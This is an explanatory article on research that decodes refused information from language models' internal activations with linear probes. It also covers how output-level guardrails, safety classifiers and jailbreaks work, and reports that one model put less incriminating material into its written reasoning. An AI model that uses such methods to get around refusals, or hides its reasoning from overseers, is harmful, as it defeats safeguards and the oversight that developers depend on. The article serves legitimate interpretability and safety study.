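# Reading refused knowledge from a language model's internal activations, and what it means for alignment

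## What does an output-level guardrail leave inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to decline some requests, and often add separate software to block text that should not reach a user. Both measures are output-level guardrails, because they act on what the model says. Their effect on the information inside the model is less clear. A model computes many numbers before it produces each word, and researchers can now decode some of the information in them. In several experiments, they have recovered an answer that a model was refusing to give. If this holds widely, it bears on how much safety developers can get by training outputs alone.

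### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in many successive layers. Given the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. At this point the vector for "Dallas" holds little more than the identity of the token.

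The vectors then pass through the layers, and each layer does two things. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "capital" and from "Dallas". A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector; each computes a change and adds it on. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, write the update from one layer to the next, leaving out minor details, as

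$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\,l-1} = \mathbf{r}^{\,l-1} + \text{Attention}(\mathbf{r}^{\,l-1}), \qquad \mathbf{r}^{\,l} = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\,l-1} + \text{MLP}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\,l-1})$$

where $\mathbf{r}^{\,l}$ is the vector at one token after layer $l$. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its values at each layer and token the model's activations, or hidden states. Activations differ from parameters. The parameters are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever the model reads, while the activations come into being afresh with every text.

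After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "Austin", "Dallas" and "Houston", with scores of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

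A model uses thousands of numbers at every position and every layer to choose one word-piece, and some of what they represent never appears in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes the Dallas sentence with "Austin". They found that internal components representing Texas linked the two cities, although the word "Texas" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that these components mattered, they suppressed them and activated the matching ones for California, and the model wrote "Sacramento". The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model and gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even here, the model used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Still, the experiment shows that a model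 can compute a fact and use it without stating it.

A model's activations can also hold unstated content that isn't a step toward its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of words the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The paper applies this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it responds to a request to count to five and introspect deeply. The model replies with only the count, but the lists from its middle layers include words like "halfway" and "done" that appear in neither the request nor the reply.

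### Where the guardrails act

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining, the longer stage, adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts ordinary text well, and gives the model nearly everything it can say about chemistry or Texan geography. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Instruction tuning then trains the same network on examples of good replies, and on rewards for replies that people or other models rate highly, until it follows instructions and turns some of them down. Shrivastava and Holtzman used this difference to put sensitive questions directly to the base versions of three open models, whose instruction-tuned versions tended to refuse them.

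Shrivastava and Holtzman cite Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining and later training mostly teaches style. This is only a hypothesis, and the word "superficial" can mislead, because later training evidently does change the model's internals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its further-trained version and finds that the further-trained version's activations show reactions such as safety concerns while it is still reading the user's message. Only a direct test can show whether later training adds such reactions and leaves the underlying facts intact, or damages the facts as well.

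Refusal training belongs to this second stage. It changes the parameters, but it judges the change by the text that comes out. A clear example comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows, where earlier models either complied or refused outright. The model first learns from worked examples of reasoning and reply. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. Each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

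$$r = h \cdot s$$

A very helpful reply that seriously breaks the policy earns nothing, since $s = 0$. A courteous refusal that points to a safe alternative might earn 0.5, with $h = 0.5$ (an invented figure) and $s = 1$. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final reply, so two models that write the same replies earn the same reward, even if only one of them still contains the forbidden information.

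A text filter operates further from the model's internals and doesn't change its parameters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which separate models monitor a conversation as it unfolds and evaluate each part of the reply in light of the prompt. When such a filter stops a reply, the guarded model has already written at least part of it. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no tester found a single method that produced answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This result measures what gets past the filter, which cannot change what the model has stored.

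Some guardrails also use the model's internal activations, not just its text. To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a small classifier that works on the guarded model's activations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards have included similar classifiers since GPT-5.6. These classifiers still control only the output, because the system flags or halts an exchange without changing the model's parameters.

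The same document shows how developers combine these layers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has trained refusals, then system-level classifiers, then offline detection of misuse. In OpenAI's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to give a group of testers access to the advanced cyber capabilities that it withholds from ordinary users. This makes most sense if the capabilities stay in the model and the safeguards control who can use them. Developers deliberately keep skills that defenders also need.

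### Suppression, erasure and two kinds of access

When a model doesn't provide a piece of information, the information may be suppressed, meaning kept out of the output, or erased, meaning removed from the model. If a model has never seen a street address, or has lost it, prompting can produce only a guess. If training has only taught the model to answer "I can't share that", the address may still be stored inside it. Someone who sees only the chat window may not be able to tell which is the case.

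Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make the same distinction, calling erasure "removal", and write that models "are not equivalent to their outputs". The usual standard for removal is to take the data out of the training set and train a new model from scratch. Even then, a model that never saw a particular phone number may produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Removing a document is different from removing everything one could infer from the remaining documents, and only the first has a clear procedure. Suppression takes fewer resources and is more flexible. The survey *SoK* (2025), which covers methods for making a trained model lose specified knowledge (unlearning), notes that suppression can act on the prompt, the hidden states or the final scores. A method that edits hidden states may therefore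 be suppression too, so where a safeguard acts does not settle whether it erases knowledge or suppresses it.

A prompt can produce suppression without any training. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) instructs models to avoid a concept and uses a small decoder to look for it in their activations. The decoder reaches an AUC of 0.86, which means that in a random pair of cases, one with the concept and one without, it ranks the one with the concept higher 86% of the time (chance is 50%). This figure alone is limited evidence, because a prompt that names a concept to forbid it has already put the concept into the model. For this reason, the paper also tests prompts that forbid the concept indirectly.

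In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by having the model withhold an answer it has to work out. They give it a question with two options, A and B, and tell it not to reveal the correct one. The model always obeys, but a decoder that takes a weighted sum of its activations recovers the correct option every time. The set-up is artificial, since the prompt tells the model to withhold the answer and the secret is a single letter. But it shows the difference between getting information from a model's output and reading it from its activations, which people easily confuse.

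Shrivastava and Holtzman name two ways of getting information from a model. Generative access means getting the model to say it, as when someone asks for the capital of Texas and reads "Austin". Representational access means decoding it from the activations, as when a researcher decodes "Texas" from the activations of a model that has written only "Austin". In the A/B experiment, generative access is gone but representational access is complete. A jailbreak restores generative access, while representational access comes from a probe, a small decoder trained on a frozen model's activations. Using a probe requires those activations, which an ordinary chat service does not expose.

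### The argument, premise by premise

From these pieces one can build an argument that output-level guardrails are weaker than they look:

1. Pretraining stores the restricted knowledge in the model.
2. Output-level training suppresses that knowledge without erasing it.
3. A simple decoder can read the knowledge from the activations.
4. Someone can obtain the activations.
5. So output-level safeguards do not contain the knowledge.

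Each step calls for its own kind of evidence, and a strong result on one is easily mistaken for support of the whole.

To show that pretraining stored something (premise 1), one can question the base model before refusal training and compare it with a model that never saw the material. Measures that bypass the output also help. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with a correct and an incorrect answer, and trains a classifier on the model's activations to tell which is which. A good score suggests that the model retains the knowledge even where its own replies are poor. This is a rather lenient test, since the classifier only has to recognise a supplied answer, and the model may still be unable to produce that answer itself.

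Testing Premise 2 requires a before-and-after comparison. If a decoder trained on the base model still works on the instruction-tuned one, the relevant part of the representation has probably survived. Another approach is to retrain the model briefly on a little of the missing material and see whether the rest comes back. Even a very high refusal rate can't distinguish suppression from erasure, because the model would fail to answer in either case.

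The evidence for premise 3 is a decoder that succeeds on cases it did not see in training, with controls to show that it reads the answer from the activations rather than working it out itself. There is also a theoretical reason to expect simple decoders to do well. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that a transformer's final step is linear (a set of weighted sums), so any feature that step uses must lie along directions a weighted sum can pick up. As a check, they trained a small network with a nonlinear final step on modular division (arithmetic with remainders). The network got about 95% of the problems right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%. Their theorem assumes that the model itself reads the feature linearly, and it takes experiments to find out whether that holds for a withheld answer.

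Premise 4 is about who can access a model's activations more than about how neural networks work. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can record its activations. For a model that a company keeps on its own servers, the relevant evidence would be about theft, insiders and exactly what the service returns to users.

The conclusion follows only if the premises all hold for the same model and the same knowledge. Shrivastava and Holtzman worked with fairly small open models and with numerical attributes, such as an average for a country, and they note that this leaves out more qualitative refused content. A number is easy to decode, but ten pages of ordered instructions may not be. "Contain" is also ambiguous, because a guardrail might hold against everyone who only types into a chat window and fail against anyone who has the model's parameters. The most direct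 test of premise 5 would compare what the same person obtains with and without the activations.

The five steps do not show that output-level training fails to align the model, that is, to make it act as its developers intend, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. A model could hold a dangerous fact and reliably never act on it, much as a pharmacist can know which doses kill and never give one. The conclusion needs the extra premise that what training hides goes on shaping behaviour in ways the developers would not want. Decoding alone cannot establish that, and Liu and colleagues warn that a successful probe can overstate how far the information controls what a model does. Better evidence would come from tasks where nobody asks for the refused information directly. Shrivastava and Holtzman tried one and found that the values they decoded often matched the way a model ranked pairs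 of items, although they had to get past its refusals to collect the rankings. Changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes with them would give still stronger evidence.

Such tests could also contradict the claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports training a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the original situations, where nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when the experimenters removed the internal representations that this training on words had created. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor but less likely to put incriminating material into its written reasoning, and the company concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading that text.

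## How does a probe read activations, and what does a high score prove?

### From activations to a prediction

To build a probe, researchers start with cases where they already know the answer. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used harmless cases drawn from official statistics on regions and companies, including 3,142 counties in the United States alone. They gave open-weight models unfinished sentences, such as one about the population of Orange County, California, in 2019, and recorded the activations. In their main set-up, the activations for each county form a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the label is the published figure. Fitting the probe means finding one weight for each number so that the weighted sum comes close to the label.

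Ridge regression, a standard method for this, chooses the weights as

$$w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y$$

Here $A$ is a table with one row for each entity (each county, say) and one column for each number in the activation vector, $y$ is the column of labels, and $w$ is the list of weights. The superscript $\top$ swaps rows and columns, and the superscript $-1$ marks the matrix inverse, the matrix version of a reciprocal. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is a positive number the researcher sets. These weights minimise the sum of the squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller and makes the probe less sensitive to chance patterns in the training data.

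Suppose that each activation vector holds a single number, already centred (shifted so that its average is zero). Three training entities have the values −1, 0 and 1, and their labels are −2, 0 and 2. Then $A^\top A = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ and $A^\top y = 2 + 0 + 2 = 4$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight is $4/(2+1) = 4/3$. For an entity held out of the fitting, with a value of 2, the probe predicts $2 \times 4/3 \approx 2.67$. The training labels are exactly twice the activations, so without the penalty the weight would be 2 and the prediction 4. The penalty shrinks the weight toward zero, which makes the prediction worse here but usually helps when the data are noisy. Shrivastava and Holtzman chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the probe on all the training entities but one, predicted the label of the missing one, repeated this for every entity, and kept the $\lambda$ with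 the smallest error.

They scored their probes with the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and the labels $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 whenever predictions and labels lie on a rising straight line. In the small example, the probe's predictions for its three training entities are −4/3, 0 and 4/3. Their correlation with the labels is a perfect 1, although two of the three are off by a third. Another common score, $R^2$, does count such misses. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the total variation of the labels, here $1 - (8/9)/8 \approx 0.89$. A high correlation therefore shows that the probe gets the order and relative spacing of the entities about right, while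 its actual figures may still be wrong.

The meaning of a high score also depends on the source of the labels. Shrivastava and Holtzman used jailbroken models' answers as labels because many of their attributes have no reliable true value. A high score in their experiments means that the probe predicts the jailbroken model's answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### How new are the test cases?

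The probe in the example had one weight and three entities. Real probes often have far more weights than entities. Buckmann and colleagues, for instance, had 4,096 weights and only 244 European regions. A perfect fit to the training data then means nothing. Suppose two entities have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and labels 7 and −3. The weights (7, −3, 0) reproduce both labels exactly, and any other two labels, even random ones, could be reproduced by using them as the first two weights. The ridge penalty makes the fit slightly less exact but doesn't solve the problem.

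This is why researchers score a probe on held-out entities. Even that score can be misleadingly high if the held-out entities closely resemble the training ones. Neighbouring counties share industries and housing markets, so a probe trained on most of a state's counties can guess the values for the rest. Buckmann and colleagues therefore used grouped splits, which put all of a state's counties in either the training set or the test set. Their probe was still much more accurate than the model's written answers on less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. On population, the written answers were at least as accurate as the probe.

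Gurnee and Tegmark faced a similar problem in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), where they used a probe to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2, an open-weight model. The activations might encode only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn where each country lies from its training labels. When they held out whole blocks of places from training, the errors grew, but the predictions were still clearly better than random.

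Choosing a layer is another way for test data to leak into the result. Researchers often fit a probe to every layer and report the best one, and if they choose it by its test score, that score is partly luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows the size of this effect in probes that judge whether medical answers are correct. With real labels, the probes reach an AUC of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers is 0.488, about chance, but the best layer averages about 0.56 over 16 combinations of model and writing style and reaches 0.62 in one of them. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on a separate validation set before looking at the test set. Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer's correlation on the held-out set itself, so their figures may be a little high.

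### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

A probe can also do well on new data because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising each word's tag. They built a similar control for a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

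| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear (linear in each of two words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but not on random labels. The neural network is nearly as accurate on random labels as on the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo.

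Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that control tasks are too unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but a control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a random task measures only the probe, after a decoder that had looked selective by other tests scored 74% on random tags.

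For facts about countries or counties, random labels instead help detect leaks from the test data. Memorising labels helps a probe only when the same items reappear in the test, as common words do, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance on held-out entities with random labels. If it scores higher, information has probably leaked from the test data. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports such a check on 13 models, using a three-class task. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with real labels and fell to about 33%, which is chance, with random ones.

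### Is it reading something else?

Passing that check does not rule out a correlated attribute. Suppose a probe predicts life expectancy well for held-out countries. People in rich countries tend to live longer, and a model's activations for "Norway" probably reflect the country's wealth, so the probe may be reading wealth. Shuffled labels cannot reveal this, because shuffling breaks the link with wealth together with the link to life expectancy. Partial correlation can. It is the correlation left between the predictions $p$ and the labels $y$ after one takes out of both what a third quantity $z$, here wealth, explains:

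$$r_{py \cdot z} = \frac{r_{py} - r_{pz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the predictions correlate with the labels at 0.80 and with wealth at 0.90, and wealth correlates with the labels at 0.85 (all invented figures), the partial correlation between predictions and labels, controlling for wealth, is only 0.15. Partial correlation can control only for attributes that someone thought to measure, and it removes only their linear relationships.

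Another control compares cases that share the suspected attribute. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still beat those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

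The most demanding comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaces the network with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. These vectors predict the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama 2. Much of Llama 2's advantage came from sorting places into the right country, and it ordered places within a country poorly. Static vectors for Wikipedia entries, which can distinguish two towns with the same name, closed most of the remaining gap.

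This kind of comparison also shows how much a model's refusal could have protected. If people can get nearly the same estimate from public word vectors, the refusal could have done little to keep it from them.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts such comparisons on a scale. The floor is the best $R^2$ one can get from simple inputs, such as the text alone, and the ceiling is the best from everything the model received. The useful score is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

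$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.6 covers 25% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling if they are 0.5 and 0.9, but 80% if they are 0 and 0.75. Garg re-examined four influential studies, on geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and the demographics of a model's users, using a floor computed from the text. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

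### Banned ingredients and a change of baseline

The conclusion of *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) depended on the baseline. Agarwal trained an open model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, which raised the share of recipes free of all five from 4% to about 90%. Before the model wrote a recipe, probes used its activations to predict which of the five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time.

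Always guessing the outcome that is more common across all ingredients gives 65% accuracy, which the probe beats by 18.8 points. But the model left out some ingredients far more often than others. In the probed recipes, it left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19%. Guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient, without looking at any activations, gives 77.4% accuracy. The probe beats this baseline by 6.4 points, and nearly all of that advantage comes from soy sauce and sugar.

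Even those 6.4 points may have nothing to do with the ban. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not anyone has forbidden it, so the probe could be detecting the cuisine. Agarwal leaves the question open, because there is no objective list of the dishes that call for soy sauce. The 6.4 is also the best result among eight probes scored on the same 100 dishes, so some of it may be luck. And the probed recipes seem to come from a model that follows the ban less reliably than the one in the main results, because only 19% of them leave out garlic, while the main model keeps all five ingredients out of about 90% of its dishes. The evidence that the model represents its ban internally is therefore slight, and much weaker than the original 18.8 points suggested.

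### Why a stronger decoder proves less

Activations can hold information that a linear probe cannot read, because the probe only computes a weighted sum. Suppose two numbers are each 1 or −1, and a label is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Over the four possible pairs, the best linear probe gives both numbers a weight of zero, but their product always equals the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) treat linear probes as the simplest members of a family of polynomial probes. The next simplest can also multiply pairs of numbers, and on a task about agreement between tokens, they beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUC.

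The extra reach makes a success harder to interpret. A model's parameters and the text it reads determine its activations. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, the activations therefore hold no information, in the strict sense, that the complete input lacks. A decoder large enough to store a list of state capitals could turn "Texas" into "Austin" using only the name from the activations. The model contributes by putting the answer into a form that a weak decoder can use. So the weaker the decoder that succeeds, the better the evidence that the model, rather than the decoder, worked out the answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman chose linear probes for this reason, although they grant that a probe's simplicity does not guarantee that the model did so.

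Generative probes contain knowledge of their own, since they are usually language models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on questions like which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better method averaged 64%, the same as Llama 3 given only the text and no activations. With Ministral, another open model, text alone did better, at 68% against 61%.

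Those questions could not distinguish the decoder's knowledge from that of the model it was reading, so Li and colleagues invented people with made-up attributes. They trained a model on biographies of these people, then used decoders that had not been trained on the biographies to read its activations. Both methods scored zero on every attribute. Next, they trained the decoder on the biographies and had it read a model that had not been trained on them. The decoder answered correctly in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the attribute and the method. Lucky guesses explain some of these correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten values. But the decoder must have got the values from its own training, because the other model had not been trained on them.

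A fluent description from a generative probe is therefore poor evidence that the probed model contains what it describes. It becomes good evidence if the same decoder fails when it gets only the text, or when it reads a model that lacks the knowledge. Weak decoders, by contrast, can miss information that the model does contain. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a linear probe's failure shows only that the information is not linearly readable where the researcher looked. It may be elsewhere in the model or in another form.

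### Present, used and expressible

Even a probe that passes all these controls is evidence only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes accurately read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but altering those activations did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, altering them changed the answer, even though probes could recover little of the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises work by Elazar and colleagues, who erased the information a probe had found in a language model and measured how the model's performance changed. The probe's score did not reliably predict how much the model depended on that information.

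A probe that reads information from a model's activations cannot show by itself that someone could get the model to generate that information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model picks the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer still finds the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. Nobody had trained the model to withhold anything in this task, so a gap between activations and output is not by itself a sign of refusal training.

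A model's output can also reveal more than a probe does. When Agarwal asked the recipe model which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time, better than any of the probes. But when asked to list the ingredients it avoids, the model named fewer than one of the five on average, and the training had made it worse at this than the original model.

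## Has refused information been decoded from models that refuse?

Researchers have decoded refused information from models, at least when the answer is a single number. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked three chat models for figures they often refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country, and found that linear probes could predict many of the answers. An early sign came in 2024, when Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues reported in *Who's asking?* that harmful content can persist in a model's earlier layers even when its reply is safe. Two papers from 2026 look for other traces of withheld information, and their results are harder to interpret.

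### Figures that models decline to give

The three models are small by current standards. Two are versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the third is Yi-6B-Chat, a 6-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them about 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders who held power between 1989 and 2023, and 1,000 invented people identified only by name. Each group had its own list of 11 to 14 numerical attributes. The list for countries included population and infant mortality, as well as average IQ and attractiveness. The list for occupations included yearly income and the share of workers with a criminal record.

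On average, the models declined 63% of the questions. Yi declined 48% and the smaller Gemma 88%. The smaller Gemma declined 83% of the questions about a country's population, which the larger Gemma always answered. The reasons for refusing probably differed between questions, since asking for the average IQ of an occupation invites prejudice, while asking for the IQ of an invented person has no answer.

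Shrivastava and Holtzman collected activations by giving each model a neutral sentence, which stated only that a document describes an entity, such as Norway or electricians, and mentioned no attribute. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict, from these activations, the answers that the same model gave once they had circumvented its refusal. They tested the regression on entities left out of the fitting.

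For the larger Gemma, the correlations were around 0.7 for most attributes, and some exceeded 0.9. For a country's average IQ, they exceeded 0.8 across models. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in the answers explained by a straight-line relationship with the predictions, so 0.7 means about half and 0.9 about four-fifths. The two smaller models did significantly worse, but many of their correlations were still around 0.6, which means about a third of the variation was explained.

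Results were best on average for countries and much weaker for political leaders and invented people. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models' answers about these people may be too erratic to predict, or that the models may have no linear representation of the attributes. Weak results are what one would hope for with invented people, because a model has no facts about them to store, and a probe could succeed only by reading what the model associates with a name.

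The neutral sentence is the best feature of the design. If the sentence had asked about IQ, the question itself might have prompted what the probe read. Because the neutral sentence doesn't ask about IQ, the activations must already carry information related to the attribute whenever the model reads about the entity. Shrivastava and Holtzman also fitted probes to activations from the prompts that had elicited the answers, which circumvented refusals in two ways. Fitting probes to these activations raised nearly all the correlations by more than 0.1 for one method, while for the other the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9.

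They describe these gains as surprisingly small, and infer that a model which has stopped refusing probably reads its answer from a stable representation rather than making one up on the spot. The figures leave more room for doubt. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the share of variation explained from 49% to 64%, which is a fair amount. Earlier in the paper, they also say that the better scores may come from models confabulating in response to the particular prompt. Most likely models do both, in proportions that vary by attribute.

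### What the correlations can and cannot establish

The labels were the models' own answers, so the probes recovered the models' associations, including prejudices, and not necessarily knowledge. Developers have good reason to want those associations removed too. But the content that worries people most, such as instructions for making something dangerous, is harmful only if it is correct, and a match with the model's own answers is not evidence that it is correct.

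The study could have run a cleaner test with population, which has official figures and which the smaller Gemma usually refuses to state. If a probe on that model's activations predicted the official figures for held-out countries, it would show that a model can hold an accurate fact that it refuses to give. The paper compares its probes only with the model's answers, so this remains untested.

The models also refused questions about some attributes much more often than others. The paper illustrates its later results with two attributes, the percentage of women in an occupation and the occupation's average IQ. The larger Gemma refused the question about women only 10% of the time, so a good probe for that attribute mostly recovers something the model is willing to state. Average IQ is a much better example of refused information, because the same model refused that question 80% of the time.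 An average across attributes can't separate these cases. Plotting each attribute's correlation against its refusal rate would show whether heavily refused information is harder to decode.

The paper also has no baseline, such as a comparison with static word vectors, to show how much of the score depends on the model. Several of the country attributes vary with national wealth, but the paper reports no partial correlation that controls for wealth.

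Choosing the best layer on the evaluation set inflates the scores, but probably not enough to matter for the strongest ones. If the evaluation set contains a fifth of the countries, or about 44 (an assumed size), a probe with no real information would typically get a correlation about 0.15 away from zero on any one layer. The best of many layers might reach 0.3 by luck. A correlation of 0.8 is far above that, but the weak result of 0.3 for political leaders might be chance.

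Finally, every answer is a single number. A regression can place countries on a scale even if the model represents the attribute only roughly, because moderate errors on each country can still leave a fairly high correlation. Shrivastava and Holtzman expect that nonlinear probes could also recover much of this kind of information, but they did not test any.

### Do probes carry over from the base model?

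To test whether the probed information was present before refusal training, Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes to the activations and answers of the three base models. They then applied those probes, without refitting them, to the chat versions' activations and compared the predictions with the answers they had already obtained from those versions.

For many attributes, the probes fitted to the base models did about as well as probes fitted directly to the chat models, most clearly for countries. They did much worse for others, especially those of political leaders and invented people, where even the probes fitted to the chat models were often poor. In the body of the paper, Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that representations of some refused information may persist through instruction tuning. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that instruction tuning does not "wholly eliminate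 or even relocate" harmful information.

A probe's weights depend on exactly how a network arranges its activations, and two networks trained separately would be unlikely to arrange them alike. So if a probe still works after instruction tuning, the tuning cannot have rearranged the relevant activations very much.

Whether the attribute itself survived is less certain, because the paper does not describe holding out any entities for this test. It treats the chat model's answers as the held-out data, so the probe may have seen every country during fitting, though only in the base model's activations. With thousands of weights and 222 countries, a probe can come close to memorising a label for each country. If it has memorised Norway's label, and the chat model's activations for Norway are nearly identical to the base model's, it will return that label whether or not those activations carry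 any information about the attribute.

A control task like the one Hewitt and Liang proposed would show how serious this is. One could assign each country a random number, train a probe to predict those numbers from the base model's activations, and test whether it predicts the same numbers from the chat model's activations. If it did, successful transfer would mainly measure how similar the two sets of activations are. Because the predictions also have to match the chat model's answers, transfer would still show that the chat model, once its refusals are bypassed, gives much the same answers as the base model. But one can check that without a probe by comparing the two models' answers.

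### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Associations that a model refuses to state would be more troubling if they affected its replies on other topics. Shrivastava and Holtzman imagine a user who mentions an occupation and asks what to study next. A model that associates the occupation with low intelligence might recommend an easy subject without mentioning IQ or triggering a refusal.

The experiment they ran is simpler. They showed the chat models two entities at a time and asked which had more of an attribute, for instance which of two countries has more income inequality. For each entity type, they sampled 15,000 pairs. That is about 61% of the 24,531 possible pairs of countries but only about 3% of the 440,391 possible pairs of occupations, although each occupation still appears in about 32 comparisons. To turn these choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a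 standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each entity a score $s$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

If Norway has a score of 2 and Denmark a score of 1, the predicted chance that the model picks Norway is about 73%. Fitting means finding the scores whose predictions best match all the choices.

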